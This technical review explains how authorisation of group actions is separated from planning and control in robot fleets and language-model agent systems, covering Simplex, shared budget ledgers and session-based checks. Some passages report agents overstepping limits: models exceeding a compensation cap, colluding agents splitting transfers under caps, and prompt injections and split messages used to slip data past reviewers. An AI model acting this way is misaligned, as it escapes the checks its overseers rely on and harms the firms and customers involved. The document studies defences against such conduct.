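# Separating authorisation of group actions from planning and control in autonomous multi-agent systems

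## Planning, control and authorisation: what each decides

An autonomous multi-agent system is a set of machines or programs that choose their own actions and share a space, a resource or a task. Examples include warehouse robots, drone fleets, driverless vehicles and teams of software agents. Engineers usually divide the work into planning, which decides what to do, and control, which carries it out. Some designs add a third part, authorisation, which decides whether the group may take the proposed action. Separating authorisation means placing that decision in a component that neither plans nor controls.

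Suppose two delivery robots in a hospital reach opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for both. Each robot's planner has picked the corridor because it is the shortest way to its destination, and each robot's controller turns the route into wheel speeds many times a second. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the robots are about to meet head-on because the system lacks a decision about the pair, namely which robot may enter and whether the other must wait. An authoriser makes that decision from facts that neither planner needs for finding a route, such as which robot is already inside, which has requested entry, and what rule the hospital sets for the corridor.

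The controller's job is to follow the plan, so it does not correct a bad one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions, describes a hypothetical robot whose internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The robot's model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

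### Terms and possible answers

| Term | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The component that chooses goals, routes, tasks or tool calls for one agent or for the group | Picks the corridor as A's way to the ward |
| Controller | The component that turns a chosen action into motor commands or software operations | Sets the speed of each wheel |
| Joint action | One action for each agent, taken together at the same step | A enters while B waits |
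| Group action | Something several agents do together, whether one proposal names it or separate proposals add up to it | Both robots in the corridor at once |
| Proposal | A group action, or one agent's part in it, submitted for permission before it happens | A's request to enter |
| Authoriser | The component, central or distributed, that decides whether a proposal may go ahead | A dispatch server, or checking modules on the robots |
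| Enforcement point | The place where an action without permission actually stops | A gate in the motor software that holds the wheels still at the entrance |
| Fallback | A simple behaviour that takes over when permission is absent | Hold position at the entrance |
| Fail closed | To refuse by default when the authoriser is unreachable or uncertain | The radio link drops and both robots wait |

If robots A and B can each either enter the corridor or wait, there are four joint actions, and the corridor's rule forbids the one in which both enter. That joint action can occur without any planner proposing it, because A and B can each make a reasonable request to enter. The authoriser and the enforcement point are separate entries because a refusal has no effect unless something enforces it. The system therefore needs complete mediation, which means that every action with an effect must pass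 through the enforcement point.

An authoriser can permit a proposal, refuse it, defer it, or permit it with changes. The planner needs to know whether a proposal was refused or deferred, because B needs another route if the corridor is closed to it for the day, but only needs to wait if A is inside. Permitting a proposal with changes requires care. If A is told to enter at half speed, it leaves the corridor later, and an answer already given to B may no longer hold. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review whose author heads a company in this field, lists five outcomes for a single machine: authorise, modify, block, fall back and escalate. The two lists largely agree, since escalating means deferring to a person and falling back follows a refusal.

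Refusing a program access to a file leaves the file unread, but a robot refused permission in mid-motion is still moving. In Or's example, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, with a quarter of a second between perception and braking, brakes that slow it by 1.6 metres per second squared, and a safety margin of 0.2 metres. Its stopping distance is the speed times the delay, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, plus the margin, which gives 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If an obstruction cuts the reliable clearance to 0.8 metres, a plain permit is ruled out, however confident the planner is. In the hospital corridor case, a robot with these brakes must therefore have its answer at least 0.95 metres before the entrance for "hold position" to work as a fallback. A fixed-wing drone cannot hold position, so it needs another fallback, such as circling.

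### Coordination, filtering, monitoring and consent

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, argues that a separate authoriser is still needed when agents can reach agreements among themselves, as robots might when they agree on who uses the corridor. His AAM/5C model, published in October 2026, is a reference design for companies whose computer systems run largely through software agents. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no measurements. Under the model's central rule, an agreement between agents is "only a proposal" and has no effect until it has passed through a fixed sequence. One layer proposes the act, a second decides on it under a signed policy, and a third issues a token limited in scope and time. An enforcement point then checks the token before the layer that holds the resource carries out the act. If the check fails,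 the act is rejected.

Goujon gives two reasons for running coordination and authorisation as separate loops. Individually permitted acts can conflict, so agents still need to coordinate. Agents can also agree on something that policy forbids, or one party to the agreement may be compromised, so agreement cannot replace permission. In the hospital, A and B might sensibly agree that A goes first, unaware that the cleaners have closed the corridor. The argument is sound, but it depends on the policy containing something that the agents' agreement lacks. If the only rule is "one robot at a time" and the robots are honest, a working agreement protocol already enforces the whole policy, and a second check is useful only as insurance against faults or dishonesty. Goujon also concedes that a compromised data source can distort the context the deciding layer relies on.

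A safety filter changes a proposed command as little as possible to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such mechanisms, describes a function that takes the current state and the desired command and returns the closest command that keeps the system within its safety constraints. In Or's account, the same operation is a projection of the desired command onto the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. This overlaps with permitting a proposal with changes, and some systems will use one component for both. But a collision filter on each hospital robot would slow A and B to a halt facing each other in the middle of the corridor, where they would be safe but unable to deliver anything. The filter also needs the action, the state and the constraints in a form it can compute with, and as Or points out, a barrier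 condition on motion does not settle whether the state estimate is valid or whether site policy permits the movement.

Monitoring after an action comes too late to count as authorisation, though it can deter violations or prompt repair. Research on rule-governed agents separates regimentation, which blocks a forbidden action beforehand, from sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to robots, where prevention matters more because a penalty cannot undo a collision or a dropped object. The paper's design combines a check before execution with a monitor during it. Over 1,000 randomised simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during execution, it cut the share of cases in which unsafe execution continued from 100% to 22.2%. The checks before execution worked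 equally well in the rival designs that had them, and only the monitor made a difference once the action was under way. Authorisation given once, before execution, can therefore cease to be valid as conditions change, which is why monitoring is also needed during the action. The results come only from simulations, and the monitor still missed a substantial share of unsafe cases.

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), a working paper on coordination, separates the procedure that selects an outcome from whether those affected agreed to that procedure. It reserves the word "authorization" for their agreement. Engineering usage is nearly the reverse, since there the word means that a designated component let the action through. In the paper's formal model, each affected party has a stake, and a decision counts as authorised when the consenting parties hold at least a given share of the total.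 The axiom sets that share at 100%, and the paper presents any lower threshold as a relaxation of it. If nurses with 60% of the stake accept the robots in the corridor and patients with the other 40% were never asked, the arrangement passes a simple majority test but fails the axiom. The dispatch server controls the corridor in either case, so even a perfectly enforced permit is not evidence that the people affected consented.

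### The reference monitor and the Simplex architecture

The idea of a separate permission check comes largely from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The report showed how a system of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system as part of the mechanism did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 or 300,000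 instructions were far too many to analyse. Control engineering has a related idea in supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor disables events that would lead a machine into a forbidden state.

The closest precedent in robotics and aviation is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to learned components, reports that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machine ran. Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety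 of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any, then quickly checks that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one does the sorting. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the same holds if a person sorting by hand takes the fast program's place.

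Commands to a moving machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. According to Sha, it is enough to know that the trusted controller can still recover from the state that follows the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this precisely for a single machine. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints. It is recoverable if the trusted controller, starting there, keeps every later state recoverable too. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

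A decision module monitors the machine and switches from the untrusted controller to the trusted one before the machine leaves the recoverable states. A common way to time the switch is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the length of one time step. At top speed, the robot in the stopping example needs 0.45 metres to brake, ignoring its reaction delay. If the module runs every tenth of a second, the robot can travel 0.12 metres between checks, so the module must switch to the trusted controller once a wall is within 0.57 metres. Control can return to the untrusted controller when the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

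Sha's in-service example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised, while its secondary controller is based on control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller is stable.

In terms of the corridor example, the decision module is both authoriser and enforcement point, and the trusted controller is the fallback. However, the module checks only whether this one machine can still recover. It does not consider the other robot's request or the hospital's rules. Its default is also the opposite of a reference monitor's. Anderson's mechanism allows only what is on the list, while Sha's allows any command unless it might lead to instability. Anyone who builds an authoriser for a group has to choose between these defaults, and often has to use one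 for physical motion and the other for permissions.

### Claimed benefits and costs

The main argument for separation is that only a small part of the system then needs to be verified. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to check than a controller built for performance, and that checking it does not become harder as the controller becomes more complex. A second claim is that engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof, because the mechanism does not depend on how that controller works. The controller can also be a person. In May 2016, after a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, an automatic system of this kind took over the F-16, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive. Qin and colleagues make the equivalent claim for planners, that operators can reconfigure the governing layer for a new site without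 modifying the agent.

These arguments are strongest for a single machine with known dynamics. In a group, whether A's move is safe depends on where B is and what B has permission to do, so the part to verify may not stay small. Hobbs and colleagues add that such mechanisms are no substitute for some confidence in the main controller and are sometimes inappropriate. Sha's version requires that faults in the untrusted part cannot corrupt the trusted part, and that the trusted part runs on time and works correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

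Delay is the most obvious drawback. Goujon sets a target of 500 milliseconds for deciding on an act, issuing the token and verifying it, in 95% of cases and excluding the time the agent spends reasoning. Nobody has yet measured whether a system can meet this target. Goujon had company software in mind, where half a second is often tolerable. A robot that kept rolling at 1.2 metres per second would travel another 0.6 metres in that time.

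A check may also refuse actions that would have been safe. Simplex does this by design, since its margin makes it switch controllers in some states that are still recoverable. Permissiveness is how many of the safe joint actions a check allows, and an authoriser that permits nothing is safe but useless. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names two key difficulties with Simplex: balancing safety against performance, and the abrupt jump in commands when control switches.

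The authoriser adds another point of failure. If it fails closed when its radio link drops, every delivery that needs the corridor stops. It can also fail while appearing to work, which is Or's main concern. In his warehouse example, the planner proposes a shortcut based on a stale map, the instruction passes a content check because it is harmless, and the controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. An authoriser that also uses that map will permit the same mistake.

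## Why permission for each agent is not permission for the group

A check that considers each hospital robot separately could let both into the corridor, where they might collide. Group actions can also go wrong without a collision. Fifty purchases can each respect a spending limit and still expose the firm to more loss than it can bear. An agent that reads private files may be harmless until it joins a team in which another agent can send email. To catch these cases, an authoriser needs information that no single proposal contains, such as what the other agents are about to do, how much they have already spent, or what they collectively know.

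### Actions that clash

*Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2018) describes two vehicles driving towards each other in the same lane. Each can stay in that lane or switch to the other one, and they collide if both make the same choice.

| | Vehicle 2 stays | Vehicle 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 stays | Collision | Safe |
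| Vehicle 1 switches | Safe | Collision |

The set of safe joint actions is S = {(stay, switch), (switch, stay)}. Suppose an authoriser gives vehicle 1 a list of permitted actions A₁ and vehicle 2 a list A₂, and each vehicle may take any action on its list without consulting the other. The possible joint actions are then all the pairs in A₁ × A₂. If A₁ contains both stay and switch, vehicle 1 has permission to take the same action as vehicle 2, whatever that is, and cause a collision. The same reasoning applies to A₂. To prevent collisions, each list must therefore contain only one action, so separate permissions can allow either (stay, switch) or (switch, stay), but not both.

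For the general case, let πᵢ(S) be the actions of agent i that appear in at least one safe joint action. These are the actions that would be safe if the other agents made suitable choices. Kim and colleagues define the coordination-free version of a controller as the product of these lists:

IND(S) = π₁(S) × π₂(S) × … × π_N(S)

IND(S) is the smallest product set that contains all of S. Separate permissions therefore allow every safe joint action and no unsafe one exactly when S = IND(S). For the two vehicles, each vehicle's list contains both "stay" and "switch", so IND(S) has four members, two of which cause collisions. If the vehicles were a kilometre apart, all four joint actions would be safe for the next second, S would equal IND(S), and neither vehicle would need to check the other's action.

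Both the safe set and the need for a joint decision therefore depend on the state of the system. Kim and colleagues let agents act independently in a state if every joint action in IND(S) leads to a next state inside a chosen safe region. They apply this test repeatedly, working backwards from the safe region, to find how many steps the agents can take before they must coordinate.

One of their examples has two agents steering a single point, one setting its horizontal speed and the other its vertical speed, each between −1 and 1. The point must stay within 0.8 of the centre, so the squares of its two coordinates may add up to at most 0.64. If the point starts at (−0.62, −0.5), just inside the edge, and both agents push outwards at full speed for a time step of 0.01, it moves to (−0.63, −0.51). The sum is then 0.657, which breaks the rule. If the first agent pushes outwards and the second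 inwards, the point moves to (−0.63, −0.49) and the sum is 0.637, which is allowed. The reverse is also allowed. Here, as on the road, whether one agent's action is acceptable depends on what the other does.

By this computation, agents that start from the centre can ignore each other for 29 steps, or 0.29 units of time. The exact figure is about 0.57. The computation gives a lower, and therefore safe, figure because it replaces continuous motion with a grid. Provided that every agent knows the state of the whole system, each can count down to the next moment when the pair must coordinate and send no messages until then.

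An authoriser for the two vehicles does not need to receive both proposals at once, but its second decision must take account of the first. It can grant "stay" to vehicle 1 and then treat that grant as a fact when vehicle 2 requests permission, which leaves "switch" as the only permitted action. Kim and colleagues point out that if the two decisions are made separately and the vehicles collide, nobody can blame one vehicle alone, since each took an action that would have been safe had the other responded properly.

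### Amounts that add up

In a purchasing fleet, no pair of orders is forbidden, but the total is limited. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) considers a firm with fifty purchasing agents, each a program built on a language model and responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000. The firm will tolerate $250,000 of exposure, meaning money it could fail to recover, over a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay well inside that limit. Then a supplier's price alert gives all fifty the same reason to buy at once. If each places one order at its cap, every order is within the agent's own limit, but together they come to $2.5 million. With an average recovery of 75%, the figure in Mohammadi's simulation, the firm loses $625,000, which is two and a half times what it will tolerate.

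The proposed remedy is a shared ledger, separate from the agents, that holds a budget for the whole firm. An order passes through it as follows.

1. **Classification.** A trusted registry works out what kind of act the agent is proposing from the tool it uses and the address the request goes to. The agent does not supply the label, so it cannot pass off a final transfer as a refundable one. If the registry cannot settle the type, it uses the most expensive one that fits.
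2. **Pricing.** A pricing service estimates what the firm would still lose after cancelling, claiming refunds and recovering what it can. It charges a cautious figure that the loss should stay below in 95% of cases. In the simulation this is 52% of the order's value, so a $15,000 order costs $7,800 of budget and a $50,000 order costs $26,000.
3. **Checking.** The ledger adds the charge to what is already reserved or spent in three accounts: the agent's, that of the workflow it belongs to, and the firm's. If any of the three would exceed its budget, the ledger refuses the order.
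4. **Reservation.** Otherwise the ledger reserves the charge in all three accounts. Checking and reserving form one indivisible operation, so two agents cannot both claim the last of the budget.
5. **Settlement.** When the order goes through, the reservation becomes spending. If the agent cancels, the ledger releases it.

Nine orders at the cap use $234,000 of the firm's account. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the ledger rejects it, even though that agent acted no differently from the previous nine. A human approver can still allow the order, but only against a separate, recorded allowance that leaves the ordinary budget unchanged.

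Under this scheme, agents gain nothing by splitting an order. Ten orders of $5,000 cost $2,600 each, for the same $26,000 total as one order of $50,000. With separate caps, colluding agents in the simulation got an entire $1.5 million transfer through by breaking it into pieces below the cap. The ledger let through $459,000, however small the pieces, and a further rule that nobody may use more than 5% of the budget cut this to $200,000.

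A shared trigger such as the price alert produces many orders at once, which the running total handles, but it can also make each order riskier. If fifty orders depend on one supplier and the supplier fails, the firm recovers less from all of them. The ledger has to raise its prices to reflect this risk, which requires either someone to declare in advance that certain orders share a cause or the pricing service to detect a pattern in the proposals. This repricing is the weakest part of the design. When the simulated trigger cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the firm's limit in 59% of runs with ordinary prices. The problem was solved when prices rose almost immediately after the trigger. With a delay of five steps in a burst lasting fifty, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps made repricing useless.

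Mohammadi ran the basic comparison 300 times. With separate checks on each agent, the fleet's losses exceeded the $250,000 limit in every run, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the ledger, losses never exceeded the limit and averaged 0.48 times it, because the ledger sets aside 52% of each order's value and the firm loses 25% on average. Separate checks kept a fleet of ten within the same limit, but losses grew to 9.7 times the limit for 200 agents and 48 times for 1,000. Mohammadi also tested an emergency stop that halted all buying once losses reached the limit. Final losses were 1.03 times the limit when the stop used current loss data, and 2.2 times when the data was fifty steps old. By the time buying halted, the agents had already placed orders that the firm could not take back.

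The ledger improves safety but blocks useful orders. When the budget equalled the firm's tolerance, all the routine orders before the burst went through, but only 14% of the orders in the burst did, and later orders had to wait for the next budget period. Doubling the budget let more orders through but broke the limit in up to 33% of runs. A human authority that could grant a limited number of exceptions did better, restoring 93% of the orders after the burst while adding $75,000 of recorded exposure.

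All of this assumes sensible charges, which the simulation supplied but a real firm would have to work out. When charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without any warning. Charging four times the correct amount was safe but let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed. When attackers got final transfers charged as refundable ones, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The ledger guarantees that the charges it records stay within budget, but keeping the firm's actual losses within the limit depends on those charges being right.

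Language-model agents also break shared limits when nobody has scripted the orders. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had five customer-service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and company policy capped the quarterly total for one customer at $40. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. All ten models they tried broke the cap, at rates from a third of runs to all of them. The agents had a tool for looking up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they used it less and paid out more. Ma and colleagues then used an automated procedure to find the fault and change the workflow's controls. None of 20 new runs broke the cap, though they retested with only one model. Access to the running total was evidently not enough while agents could choose whether to check it.

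### Capabilities that combine

Some dangers come from combining different abilities rather than from adding up amounts. Suppose agent 1 can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and agent 2 can email outsiders but cannot read the records. Neither agent can disclose a record to an outsider on its own, but together they can if agent 1 sends the record to agent 2 in a message and agent 2 emails it out.

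*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) turns this into a general test. The model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Under each rule, a group that has certain capabilities gains others. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the group has after applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The example has three capabilities, "read", "email" and "disclose", and one rule, that "read" and "email" together give "disclose", which is forbidden. Applying the rule to {read} or {email} alone adds nothing, so each agent is safe. The closure of {read, email} is {read, email, disclose}, so the pair is unsafe.

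A minimal unsafe set of capabilities, such as {read, email}, becomes safe if any one member is removed. Under the coalition criterion, a group of individually safe agents is unsafe if and only if their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. Individually safe agents can reach something forbidden together only if some new capability requires at least two existing ones. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Joint requirements are therefore common in tool use, but because these were ordinary tasks, the figure doesn't measure how often such requirements lead to harm. Spera works for a software company and has a provisional patent on the method.

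The paper proposes listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance and comparing each new coalition with the list. The list can be very long. If a forbidden result needs ten ingredients and either of two tools can supply each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe combinations of tools. Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. This appears to be a mistake, because an authoriser can check the definition quickly by computing the set's closure, then recomputing it with each member left out in turn. To check a particular coalition, an authoriser can skip the list and apply the rules directly to the combined capabilities. This takes time proportional to the size of the rulebook, although writing a complete rulebook is harder than applying it.

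The criterion is also strict, because it concerns what a group could do. A team with both "read" and "email" always fails, even if it only ever emails suppliers about deliveries. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking what the group has done so far in a session. A session is one task that a user gives to an agent, which may pass parts of it to other agents. A policy lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending messages outside the company. An authoriser outside the models records the action types used in the session and refuses any proposed action that would complete a listed pair.

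In the example, the team may read a confidential record or email an outsider, but not both, so the authoriser refuses whichever comes second. An agent that takes on part of the task inherits every restriction on the agent that delegated it the work, and cannot remove any. The policy can also list ordered sequences of three or more action types, because an attacker might first copy a document to an unprotected location and then send it from there.

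Muruaga proves that this check prevents every prohibited outcome under three assumptions. The first is that the list is complete, meaning that for every prohibited outcome it includes a pair of action types that the outcome requires. The proof relies on the first action of the pair already being on record when an agent proposes the second. The complete list stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks from InjecAgent, a public test collection, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing from the list.

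The proof also assumes that the authoriser handles proposals one at a time. If one agent proposes to read and another to send at the same moment, and the authoriser checks both before recording either, it will approve both. Finally, the proof assumes that the list stays fixed during the session. A user's task may exempt a pair beforehand, because some work requires reading a confidential file and sending it out, but no model can add an exemption later. Otherwise, a malicious instruction hidden in a document could lead an agent to remove the restriction meant to block it.

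Even when all three assumptions hold, the record ends with the session, so an attacker can evade the check by reading data in one session and sending it in another. Muruaga accepts this limitation, which is serious for groups whose members work for different users. The check also can't stop an attack that does its damage through a single permitted action. Of InjecAgent's 510 attacks of this more direct kind, 60.4% still succeeded. The share of user tasks that agents completed also fell, by 13.9 percentage points in 949 trials on AgentDojo, another public test. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions that needed sign-off. These figures are for Muruaga's whole system, which applies five other checks.

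### Information that combines

A list of action types does not distinguish between customers' records, although a company may be allowed to send one record and forbidden to send another. Protected information may also be split between agents. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an access code, 1234, where one agent holds 12 and another holds 34. Both agents' messages pass a check for the complete code because each contains only half of it. A third agent then joins the halves and proposes to send the code to someone who should not have it.

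The FlowReview system reviews the collected messages and notes together to identify the protected item they add up to. It then looks up whether policy permits this use of the item, given who is acting and where the item is going. Finally, a fixed program that contains no language model allows or blocks the action.

In the main experiment, the researchers divided protected items among messages, agents or stored notes and confirmed that each piece passed review on its own. In one recorded run, three agents held six, five and five fields of a sixteen-field incident report. The researchers kept the pieces, the policy and the proposed action the same, and changed only whether the reviewer examined the pieces separately or together. They tested 480 proposals that the policy prohibited and 480 that it authorised. Separate review let through 413 of the prohibited actions (86.0%), while combined review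 let through none. Under each method, 459 of the 480 authorised actions succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues count the authorised actions as well, in what they call authorisation-paired evaluation. Each test pairs a prohibited use with an authorised use that the task requires. Let D be 1 if the prohibited use happens and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the authorised use happens and 0 if not. The score is C = (1 − D) × A, which is 1 only if the system blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorised one. A system that refuses everything has D = 0, which looks perfect, but it also has A = 0, so its score is 0. Most of the results on shared limits and capabilities would be easier to compare if they used this score.

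The 86.0% figure depends on two choices in the experiment. The researchers built the fragments so that separate review could not recognise them, so the result shows that the mechanism can occur but does not estimate how often it occurs in real work. They also let an action go ahead whenever the reviewer could not identify a protected item. If the reviewer had blocked those actions instead, separate review would have stopped the prohibited actions, but also the authorised ones that depended on the same fragments.

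Combined review has a milder form of the same weakness, because the reviewer must also recognise the item. In another experiment, fifteen agents each held part of a record and reported to a sixteenth. The reviewer had every field, but in 19 of 168 cases it could not establish that the fields belonged together and did not block the action.

Leaks were also much rarer when language models wrote the messages themselves. In 60 paired tests, the agent that assembled the pieces recovered the prohibited item in 3, all with Gemma3-27B. Combined review blocked all three. But the authorised item went through in only 15 of the 60, so leaks were rare partly because the models were poor at putting the pieces together. More capable models would probably recover both items more often.

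### Whether tighter individual limits would be enough

Withdrawing enough individual permissions will prevent any unsafe joint action, so as far as safety goes, these examples show only that the individual permissions were too generous. But withdrawing them also reduces the group's permissiveness, and the examples allow a rough measure of how much.

A standing rule that vehicle 1 stays and vehicle 2 switches prevents the collision but also excludes one of the two safe joint actions. This loss is negligible when both actions are equally convenient, which is why road traffic relies so heavily on fixed conventions. If a wall blocks vehicle 2 from switching, however, the rule excludes the only joint action that would work.

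Separate permissions rule out more safe joint actions as the group grows. Suppose ten robots share the hospital corridor and only one may enter at a time. There are eleven safe joint actions: all ten wait, or any one of them enters while the rest wait. If two robots both have standing permission to enter, they may enter together, so only one named robot can have that permission. This keeps two of the eleven safe joint actions, or two of N + 1 for N robots. A timetable that gives each robot its own slot is fairer, but it leaves the corridor empty whenever a robot has no delivery during its slot.

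For the purchasing agents, the obvious individual limit is an equal share of the budget, $250,000 ÷ 50 = $5,000 each. Total charges then cannot exceed the firm's limit, and no agent needs to know what the others are doing. But each order uses budget equal to 52% of its value, so $5,000 covers an order of at most about $9,600. The median order in the simulation is about $15,000 and uses $7,800 of budget. An equal split would therefore refuse more than half of all orders, even on a day when the other forty-nine agents bought nothing and left $245,000 unspent. It would refuse still more if the $5,000 limited the order's full value. The shared ledger approves the $15,000 order whenever $7,800 remains in the firm's account and the agent and its workflow have enough left in theirs. It still refuses many orders during a burst, when the money is running out.

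Unequal shares would suit agents with larger needs, if someone could predict those needs. Neither equal nor unequal shares deal with shared causes. If one supplier's failure reduces recovery on every order, all fifty individual limits are too loose at the same time.

Restricting the agents individually means taking email away from one or records away from the other, and the team then loses every legitimate use of that capability. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar loss from restricting information. They tested a reviewer that withheld values by type, regardless of which particular value the policy protected. It usually withheld the prohibited value, but it never also delivered the permitted value of the same type, so it scored zero on the paired test. Once the system could tell the two values apart and enforced its decision mechanically, it scored about 99% and leaked no exact copy of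 a prohibited value in 2,304 trials.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that, for some policies, a separate check on each action must either miss violations or refuse some compliant behaviour.

Individual limits have the clear advantage that they keep working when the agents cannot communicate. As Mohammadi acknowledges, computers that jointly enforce a hard budget must coordinate before they approve an order that might exceed it. A ledger that fails closed stops all buying when its network goes down. A firm could combine the two approaches by setting aside $50,000 of the budget as fifty allowances of $1,000, which agents may use when the ledger is unreachable, and running the other $200,000 through the ledger. Agents can safely use the allowances without checking the ledger because the firm has already counted all of them as spent.

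## What passes between planner, authoriser and controller

A shared ledger keeps a firm within its budget only if the order that reaches the supplier is the one approved against the ledger. A proposal is handed over several times between planning and execution, and at each handover it can change, go out of date or bypass the check.

### One request, step by step

Suppose robot A in the hospital wants to use the narrow corridor. In a complete design, its request goes through seven steps.

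| Step | For robot A | If the design leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | "Robot A, enter corridor 3, north end, 1.2 m/s" | A rule about "enter" misses a command called "traverse" |
| Check | Rule: one robot at a time. State: corridor empty | The authoriser overlooks robot B |
| Answer | Permit | The planner cannot tell whether to wait or find another route |
| Permission | A signed message naming the robot, the corridor and an expiry time | The controller has only the planner's word for it |
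| Verification | A gate in the motor software checks the message | A refusal stops nothing |
| Execution | The controller drives in | A keeps B out of a corridor it is not using |
| Record | The request, policy, state and answer go into a log | Nobody can work out later why A was inside |

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, defines the check formally. This is a vendor's own paper: Fatmi works at Faramesh Labs and is describing its system for controlling software agents. The decision is a function of three inputs:

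decide(action, policy, state) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}

The state includes anything a rule may refer to, such as money spent so far or approvals already given. An action may go ahead only if the answer is "permit". If a fault, a timeout or a missing policy prevents an answer, the system blocks the action.

Human approval works through the same function. When the result is "defer", a person may approve the action, but the approval only changes the state. The authoriser then runs the check again, which matters if the policy changed or the budget ran out while the person was deciding.

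To treat requests for the same action alike, the authoriser has to recognise them even when they are worded differently. Fatmi's system translates every proposal into a form with fixed fields: who is acting, on which system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the effects could reach, and the context. The form leaves out the agent's reasons. In the paper's example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded software commands all produce the same form. The system then computes a hash of the form, a short code that changes if any field changes, and uses it to identify the action from then on.

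Someone has to write the vocabulary, though. If a new tool calls deployment "ship" and nobody has listed that word, the authoriser won't recognise the operation. It will then refuse it needlessly if the policy allows only listed operations, or let it through if the policy allows anything not forbidden.

The whole decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, and at most 9.61 milliseconds in 95% of cases. That is a small part of Goujon's half-second target, but the test ran on a single workstation with no network delay.

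Each log entry holds the policy version, the answer, the time, and hashes of the action, the state and the previous entry. Altering or removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. An operator can also run old requests against a stricter policy to see which ones it would refuse, but only if the firm has kept the original actions and states, because they cannot be recovered from their hashes. The log records only decisions, so it can prove that A had permission to enter the corridor, but only the controller's log can show whether A went in.

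### Who proposes and who commits

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, divides an agent system into two functions. The coordination protocol determines which agent proposes next and collects its proposal. The commit discipline determines what happens to that proposal. In simplified form:

coordination protocol: (state, agents) → (agent, action)

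commit discipline: (state, action, time) → next state

In the full definitions, both also take outside inputs, such as replies from language models and the order in which agents happen to act.

Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, shows each agent only its part of the state and handles one proposal at a time. Its commit discipline works out the state a proposal would produce and tests it against every rule. If all the rules hold, the new state replaces the old one. Otherwise the state stays as it was, the log records which rule failed, and for some rules the proposal goes to a person. In Sterling's example, two agents share $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Whichever proposal comes first succeeds, and the other fails.

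The order affects only who gets the money, not whether spending stays within the budget, so engineers can change priorities and scheduling in the coordination protocol without touching the part that protects the budget. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, as long as they held at the start. The core of the argument is that only the commit discipline can change the state, and it never adopts a state that breaks a rule. According to Sterling, a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, but this core is short enough to check by hand.

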